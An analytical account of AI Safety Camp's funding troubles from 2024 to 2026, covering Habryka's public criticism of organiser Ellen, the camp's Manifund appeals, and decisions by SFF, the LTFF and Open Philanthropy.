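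Ellen asked whether Habryka was objecting to the tweets about generative AI, the intensity of the messaging or the argument about control. Habryka answered that it was "definitely not" about strategic messaging. He said that Ellen kept making "incomprehensible arguments that don't make any sense", got "triggered" when anyone tried to explain why, and made wrong statements with great confidence. Ellen objected to people passing judgement before discussing the disagreement, especially when their authority would lead others to accept it. Habryka replied that people had already spent many hours on detailed feedback, and that if this did not entitle them to reach a judgement, nobody could ever be judged.

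Ellen had a point, because Habryka did not identify any mistaken step. Habryka's opinion was influential on LessWrong, and he could have let readers check it by linking to one of the exchanges he had in mind. Others had made specific objections, however. During the 2022 camp, Bushnaq had argued with Ellen and Landry that a superintelligent AI could counteract the evolutionary pressures on its own parts. Bushnaq recalled that Ellen engaged "with a lot of energy and in good faith", which does not fit Habryka's description of how Ellen took criticism. But neither Bushnaq nor another critic, Quintin Pope, felt able to get their objections across, and Bushnaq eventually found the discussion "draining and pointless".

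Bushnaq still liked and respected Ellen, but thought that "crank" was roughly right as a description of him on this technical question. Habryka had not used that word in the thread. Ellen pointed out that Bushnaq had introduced it, and said that calling an argument unconvincing is not a counterargument.

Ellen remembered taking Bushnaq's objections seriously and investigating them after Bushnaq had left the discussion. A 2023 comment on Ellen's Manifund profile describes reaching a limit after more than a hundred conversations with people in effective altruism and neighbouring communities, who then carried on as before. So both sides thought they had explained themselves enough. In the hashiness plan, applicants were asked not to look for flaws until they accurately understood the model. That is a fair request for a difficult proof, but it makes it easy to treat a critic who gives up as someone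 who never understood.

### Whether Ellen had harmed the camp

Another commenter asked why Ellen's views should affect funding when the camp had a strong track record. Habryka said he had heard from "many people near AI Safety camp" that the camp had got worse because Ellen had changed. He therefore thought the older results no longer applied. He also thought the record of the last few camps was negative, though "not purely so, and not with great confidence".

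Bushnaq took this seriously and offered to reconsider supporting the camp if Habryka would share, even privately, what people had told him. Bushnaq was close to the camps but had heard nothing of the kind, and thought the recent ones were "very obviously good". Bushnaq also didn't think Ellen had become more of a crank since the 2022 camp. If that is right, Ellen's views don't explain well any decline after that camp. Habryka's sources may have known things that Bushnaq did not, but Habryka gave no details in the thread.

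Linsefors could not see how Ellen's views would have lowered the quality of projects, because the research leads largely ran them and Ellen had not accepted any that she would have rejected. Her agreement with Ellen's choices is good evidence that Ellen was not filling the camp with projects that only someone with Ellen's views would want. It is weaker evidence that the projects were good, since Linsefors herself accepted most reasonable plans, and it doesn't account for people who never applied.

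Habryka thought Ellen put some people off the camp. Linsefors would have been surprised if the number was significant, but Habryka had heard at least three or four conversations in which people had substantial hesitations about the camp because of Ellen. He did not say whether they feared for their reputations or expected a bad experience. He would also advise people not to take part because of Ellen, and expected almost any informed person he knew to count Ellen among their top three considerations.

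Applications for the tenth edition had nevertheless risen by 65 per cent, according to Ellen. So Ellen was not driving away newcomers in general. The camp may still have lost some well-connected researchers, who are the people Habryka would hear from and probably those most able to lead a good project. If people followed Habryka's advice, he would be partly responsible for that loss.

He also cared about who gets to influence a community's culture and where it is heading, a concern that no list of successful alumni could answer. In both 2024 and 2025, the camp had about five stop or pause projects and roughly five times as many others, for which Ellen handled only logistics. By that measure, Ellen had limited influence over what newcomers worked on. But Ellen hoped for more stop and pause projects in 2026, and was the only organiser who had stayed from the beginning.

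Linsefors saw that as a reason to be grateful. She wrote that the camp needed at least one person with a long-term commitment, and that without one it would have about a 50 per cent chance of dying out each year. Ellen had always been that person, and he did most of the fundraising. Linsefors was not available for the role. She vouched for Kralisch as her replacement as an organiser, but thought it too early to say whether he could take on Ellen's role. Her account gives anyone who values the camp a strong reason to put up with Ellen's views. It would do little to reassure Habryka, because it implies that Ellen is more important to the camp than one would guess from the number of stop and pause projects.

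### Objections to stopping AI

The former participant whose comment Habryka answered thought technical safety research was valuable, but believed the camp was probably harmful on balance because it supported anti-AI campaigns. Austin Chen hesitated to give more than $1,000, partly because the stop and pause agenda seemed polarising and partly because Chen might end up believing that "AGI sooner would be good". Ellen replied that slowing AI down need not divide people, since it would also give alignment researchers more time.

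In January 2024, Barnett worried about how people would carry out the advocacy. Three of the four projects in Ellen's stream involved communication or politics, and Barnett feared that they would make people in AI safety "seem crazy, uninformed, or careless". Barnett also worried that newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's views were. Ellen answered that each project was carefully limited. One, for example, supported creative professionals in bringing claims under existing law, and another would assess possible messages to Congress without sending them. Ellen had hesitated over the Congress project and accepted it on condition that its lead recruited people with experience in policy communication. Barnett remained fairly worried but thought the camp was probably good on net.

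People can support these projects without believing that AGI is uncontrollable. Linsefors thought that alignment was probably possible but that researchers were not on track to solve it in time, so she wanted AI development to slow down. She had suggested listing the stop and pause projects first on the camp's website. A commenter who respected the Stop AI protest told its organisers that if they tied their campaign to a claim that extinction was more than 99 per cent likely, even natural allies would have to disagree with them in public. Habryka could favour stopping AI and still think that Ellen argued for it badly.

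Ellen's manner had probably also lost the camp some goodwill. In the comments under *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Ellen acknowledged that public criticism of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, for supporting AI companies had been "quite in your face" and had not improved the camp's chances there. Ellen stood by the content but wanted to word such criticism more carefully.

### Habryka's reasons in 2024 and 2025

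Habryka blamed weak research leads and unexciting projects in 2024, when he was explaining a recommendation about the LTFF's money. His explanation in 2025 of why he would not support the camp himself was that he blamed Ellen. These reasons are compatible, because he believed that the camp had got worse because of Ellen and may have seen the weak leads as one of the results.

But Ellen's choice of projects can explain little of that weakness. Only four of the ninth edition's 26 projects were in Ellen's stream, by Barnett's count, and Linsefors had chosen the rest. If Ellen lowered the quality, it would have been mainly by deterring better project leads, and Habryka's evidence for that was a few conversations and his impression of what people he knew would think.

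It is also odd that Habryka would have considered funding the camp without Ellen when, a year earlier, he had liked only a small fraction of its projects. He may have expected better projects under someone else, or changed his mind about the rest, and he promised only to consider it. The organisers could have addressed the complaint about projects by selecting them more strictly. To address the complaint about Ellen's judgement, they would have had to replace him, and Linsefors did not know who could keep the camp going after that.

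## Who funded the camp from 2024 to 2026, and who did not

From 2024 to 2026, the organisers raised most of the camp's money from private donors on Manifund and from SFF. They reported no funding from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy.

Each Manifund appeal had a goal and a lower minimum, below which it would fail. The totals given here are the sums of the gifts listed on Ellen's Manifund profile in late November 2026. Some are slightly higher than the organisers' figures because a few people gave late.

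| Edition | Minimum | Goal | Raised on Manifund | Gifts | Raised without the two largest gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $28,000 | $58,000 or $313,000 (two example budgets) | $68,463 | 35 | $38,463 |
| 11 | $15,000 | $300,000 | $45,185 | 25 | $13,165 |
| 12 | $20,000 | $90,000 | $40,290 | 5 | $190 |

Five gifts, of between $12,020 and $40,000, supplied two-thirds of this money. Ellen's profile gives the amounts but not the givers.

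### The tenth edition

The January 2024 appeal succeeded, though Manifund's staff had to extend the deadline by two weeks. Donors had given $48,257, including two gifts of $15,000, by the time the organisers first withdrew money. A year later, in the appeal for the eleventh edition, Ellen reported income of $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF. The SFF money came from its "speculation grantors", who can make small grants before the fund's main round, and SFF made no main grant.

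That comes to $103,000, and later gifts on Manifund added about $3,000. But the tenth edition cost $189,000, according to Ellen's final report. Of that, $110,000 went to salaries for three organisers, $76,000 to stipends, and $3,000 to software and the teams' expenses. The organisers therefore spent about $83,000 more than they had reported receiving.

Part of the explanation is in an update from about July 2024, which is still on the tenth edition's Manifund page. Ellen wrote that the organisers had "found funds" for the edition's salaries and for backpay, but did not say where. The $103,000 was the figure Ellen gave when asked about all the money the camp had raised in the previous twelve months. If that answer was complete, the rest was probably money the camp already held. The largest such sum on record is the $255,000 that the organisers had frozen after FTX's bankruptcy. They may have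 decided that some of it was safe to spend, but they have not said so publicly.

### The eleventh and twelfth editions

For the eleventh edition, Ellen told donors what each level of funding would buy. With $15,000, the organisers would support ten projects without running a full camp. With $40,000 they would run the camp for 25 projects, and with $70,000 they could pay a third organiser and take 35. Most of the $300,000 goal was for stipends.

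Seventeen small and medium gifts came to $7,980, about half the minimum. Two others, of $12,020 and $20,000, brought the total to exactly $40,000. Whoever gave them had evidently read the list and wanted a full camp to go ahead. With an expected surplus of $21,000 from earlier camps, the organisers could pay Ellen and Kralisch $30,500 each but had nothing left for stipends. Bushnaq gave another $5,000 late in 2025.

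The twelfth edition depended even more on a single donor. In January 2026 Ellen asked for at least $20,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* and offered a new incentive, with SFF matching donations dollar for dollar until 31 March. Soon afterwards one person or organisation gave $40,000, while the other four gifts came to $290.

SFF had promised up to $110,000 in matching money. The organisers said $90,000 of this was left when the appeal opened and $50,000 was left later, so they had apparently raised $60,000 that qualified by then. Matching would bring that to $120,000, slightly less than the $126,000 they had budgeted for salaries and project support. They had hoped for up to $180,000, which would have let them plan further ahead and look for another organiser.

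### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's change of mind

SFF asks a group of evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, how much they would value giving each applicant more money. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each of them. The system favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not, so an unusual programme with one strong supporter should do better than it would under a vote.

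The camp nevertheless does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). According to Ellen, one person at SFF called themselves "a big believer in this project", and the fund explained that it had about 100 applicants and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. Yet SFF gave away $19.9 million in that round, including $639,000 to MATS. This was more than the $5 million to $15 million it had estimated, so money was short only relative to the number of good applicants.

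Two projects that had begun at the camp also received grants. The AI Standards Lab shared $184,000 with a partner, and the project on uncontrollability received $135,000. SFF gave the camp no main grant, but in the same round it funded research into the argument that had damaged Ellen's reputation. Ellen's views alone are therefore a poor explanation for the refusal.

A year later the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $200,000 for the camp. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes the whole amount to the Freedom Track, one of two specialised panels, which had three recommenders. The six on the Main Track recommended $289,000 for MATS and nothing for the camp. Of the $200,000, $110,000 was the matching pledge. The remaining $90,000, including a $20,000 speculation grant, did not depend on other donors.

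SFF recommended $34.3 million in 2025, up from $19 million the year before, so it could fund applicants further down its list. It also gave applicants a boost in the evaluation if they agreed to take some of their money as matching funds, as the camp did. Both changes could have helped the camp without anyone revising their opinion of the projects.

The Freedom Track's recommenders included Nell Watson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Watson had given the camp $200 in the previous appeal and described it as a "wellspring of support" for Watson's projects over several editions, so Watson knew the camp well but was not a detached judge of it. SFF does not disclose which recommender wanted to fund the camp. Watson and Mowshowitz had also both served on the track in 2024, when the camp got no main grant.

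### Mowshowitz's endorsement

The organisers opened their appeals for the eleventh and twelfth editions with a quotation from Mowshowitz. He called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" and said that it could achieve far more than its cost suggested. He also said that he would start there if he were going to back such a programme.

This was valuable publicity from someone who had read many competing applications. But he introduced the praise with "by all accounts" and added that everyone said the organisers were great, so he was mostly reporting the camp's good reputation. The last part of the quotation was also conditional. It came from a charity guide that drew on what he had learned as an SFF recommender. Mowshowitz explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that the guide would be "purely positive" and that he would leave out charities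 about which he had too little good to say. The organisers dated the quotation November 2024 in one appeal and November 2025 in the next, but the wording was the same, so it should count as one assessment.

### Whether Habryka put donors off

The camp's appeal raised more than twice its minimum despite Habryka's first comment, which he posted under it. The camp had $7,000 in pledges the day before the discussion began. Donors might have given more without his comment, but there is no way to tell.

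Without the two largest gifts, donations fell by two-thirds between the tenth and eleventh editions and then almost disappeared, as the last column of the table shows. Habryka made his harsher comments, about Ellen, during the appeal for the eleventh edition. But this was also the second year running that the organisers had said the camp might end, and one commenter warned them that they could only write that so many times. By the third appeal, SFF had promised $200,000, and small donors may reasonably have thought that the camp no longer needed their money.

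The best direct evidence comes from Austin Chen, who had approved the tenth edition's appeal for Manifund. In comments preserved on Manifund, Chen found that appeal "pretty compelling", noted that trusted people were vouching for the organisers, and was pleased that they had attracted many donors instead of one established funder. By the next appeal, Chen wondered whether Habryka's claim of falling quality explained other donors' reluctance.

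Habryka had not made that claim on Manifund. He did not comment on the tenth edition's page, and his profile there, in a copy from about autumn 2025, lists comments on other projects but none on the camp. Chen came across the claim elsewhere, and admitted to having no inside knowledge of the camp and relying mostly on what was online. Chen was also worried about the stop and pause projects and about Linsefors's departure, but described none of these thoughts as strongly held and donated despite them.

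Another donor, who pledged $500, called the reluctance of other funders "a major question mark". Bushnaq recalled that during the previous year's appeal, people had read the glowing reviews from alumni but became sceptical when they saw that the usual funders were staying away. Bushnaq thought those funders had repeatedly been wrong about the camp, and gave $5,500 in total.

If that is how donors reasoned, Habryka's recommendation to the LTFF probably did the camp more harm than anything he wrote in public. The LTFF's largest grant to the camp, $85,000, was more than any of the three Manifund appeals raised. Without the fund's support, the camp also lost a sign of approval that others looked for. But the LTFF might have stopped funding the camp even without his recommendation, because of its higher standards.

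### Five explanations from a former participant

Early in 2025 a former participant, who had raised money for effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary, published an analysis of the camp's trouble with funders. The writer considered the camp's record excellent and attributed the trouble to almost everything else. The writer had no grantmaking experience and relied on other people's opinions of the projects.

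The first complaint was that donors could not pay for technical research without also supporting advocacy. Ellen replied that separate budgets would divide the camp into factions, each raising money for itself, and that the organisers spent at least half their time on work for the whole programme. These drawbacks are real, but small compared with having no camp. Chen is the type of donor who might have given more to a separate technical budget.

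The second was Ellen's public image, which the writer thought made it hard for grantmakers to be associated with the camp. One of the organisers agreed that this was making it harder to get funding, but said there would be no camp without Ellen. Donors worried about their reputations could give anonymously, as some had done before, but a fund that publishes its grants could not.

The writer also considered stipends unnecessary, since SPAR, a similar part-time programme, ran without them. Ellen replied that the tenth edition had paid $1,000 each to 42 participants, all from low-income countries, and guessed that most of them could use the money to focus on their projects. The organisers had turned down 81 other requests. Stipends account for most of the gap between the $40,000 needed to run an eleventh camp and the $300,000 goal. One commenter suspected that such a large goal made small gifts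 seem pointless.

The fourth explanation resembled Habryka's 2024 criticism. The writer had heard from several knowledgeable people that the standard for project leads was too low, and feared that the weakest projects discouraged strong researchers from leading projects there. The organisers replied that they were not trying to attract well-known researchers, who could find collaborators without the camp, but to start worthwhile projects that would not otherwise happen. This reply fits the camp's purpose, but it gives a funder who dislikes the current projects little reason to expect better ones.

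Finally, the writer thought the organisers explained themselves poorly and should answer common objections in their appeals. The organisers found it hard to guess what people misunderstood, but had begun drafting something similar. They were reluctant to restructure the camp based on speculation about what funders wanted, and pointed out that it had survived every year since 2017.

### Open Philanthropy

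According to the same analysis, it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund a camp that Ellen helped to run. Eli Rose, who led the grantmaker's work on building the field and had evaluated the camp, disagreed. Rose wrote that the organisers' involvement in the Stop AI protests had played no part in the refusal, and that Open Philanthropy would probably not give much weight to protests alone when judging a training programme.

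Rose did not give the reasons. Ellen had given a different account in 2024, saying that the camp had mostly not applied because Open Philanthropy's programmes were for university courses, individuals' career decisions or selective schemes for highly talented young people. The organisers had sent one short application early in 2023, asking Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, but it was unsuccessful. They were also unwilling to choose research topics to please a funder. The camp deliberately does not select for talent, so it would have been a poor match for these programmes regardless of its organisers' public statements.

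### Scarcity, imitation and weak fundraising

The camp was in danger because money was short after FTX collapsed. It was among the programmes that lost out even though SFF was giving away more than it had planned, because of the evaluators' doubts about its projects, its broad and unselective format, and perhaps Ellen's reputation.

Donors probably magnified the effect of those doubts by copying one another. The former participant had met dozens of people at conferences who liked the camp, did not know why it lacked funding, and thought somewhat less of it because it did. Even a sensible refusal can mislead the next donor, who may mistake five people copying one another for five separate judgements. The organisers could have interrupted this with better fundraising, for example by publishing funders' objections with replies. But they had little time for it, and their existing appeals evidently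 persuaded the donors who kept the camp running.

### The position in December 2026

In August 2026 EA Funds launched a successor to the LTFF, which was closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the fund's managers gave reasons for the closure that did not concern AI Safety Camp: many other grantmakers now supported AI safety, the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and unusual grants created legal and reputational difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where the fund was based.

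About $2.8 million of the remaining money was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. The platform uses SFF's method of combining evaluators' priorities. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with Tallinn among the funders. Another $0.9 million went to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the fund's grants as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure" and includes field-building among the areas the fund supports. This approach sounds closer to the camp's than Open Philanthropy's programmes were.

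Ellen and Kralisch were still coordinating the camp in late November 2026. The twelfth edition would begin in January 2027 if the camp kept to its usual calendar. Ellen's Manifund account held $13,021, and he had not yet launched a fundraising appeal for a thirteenth edition.
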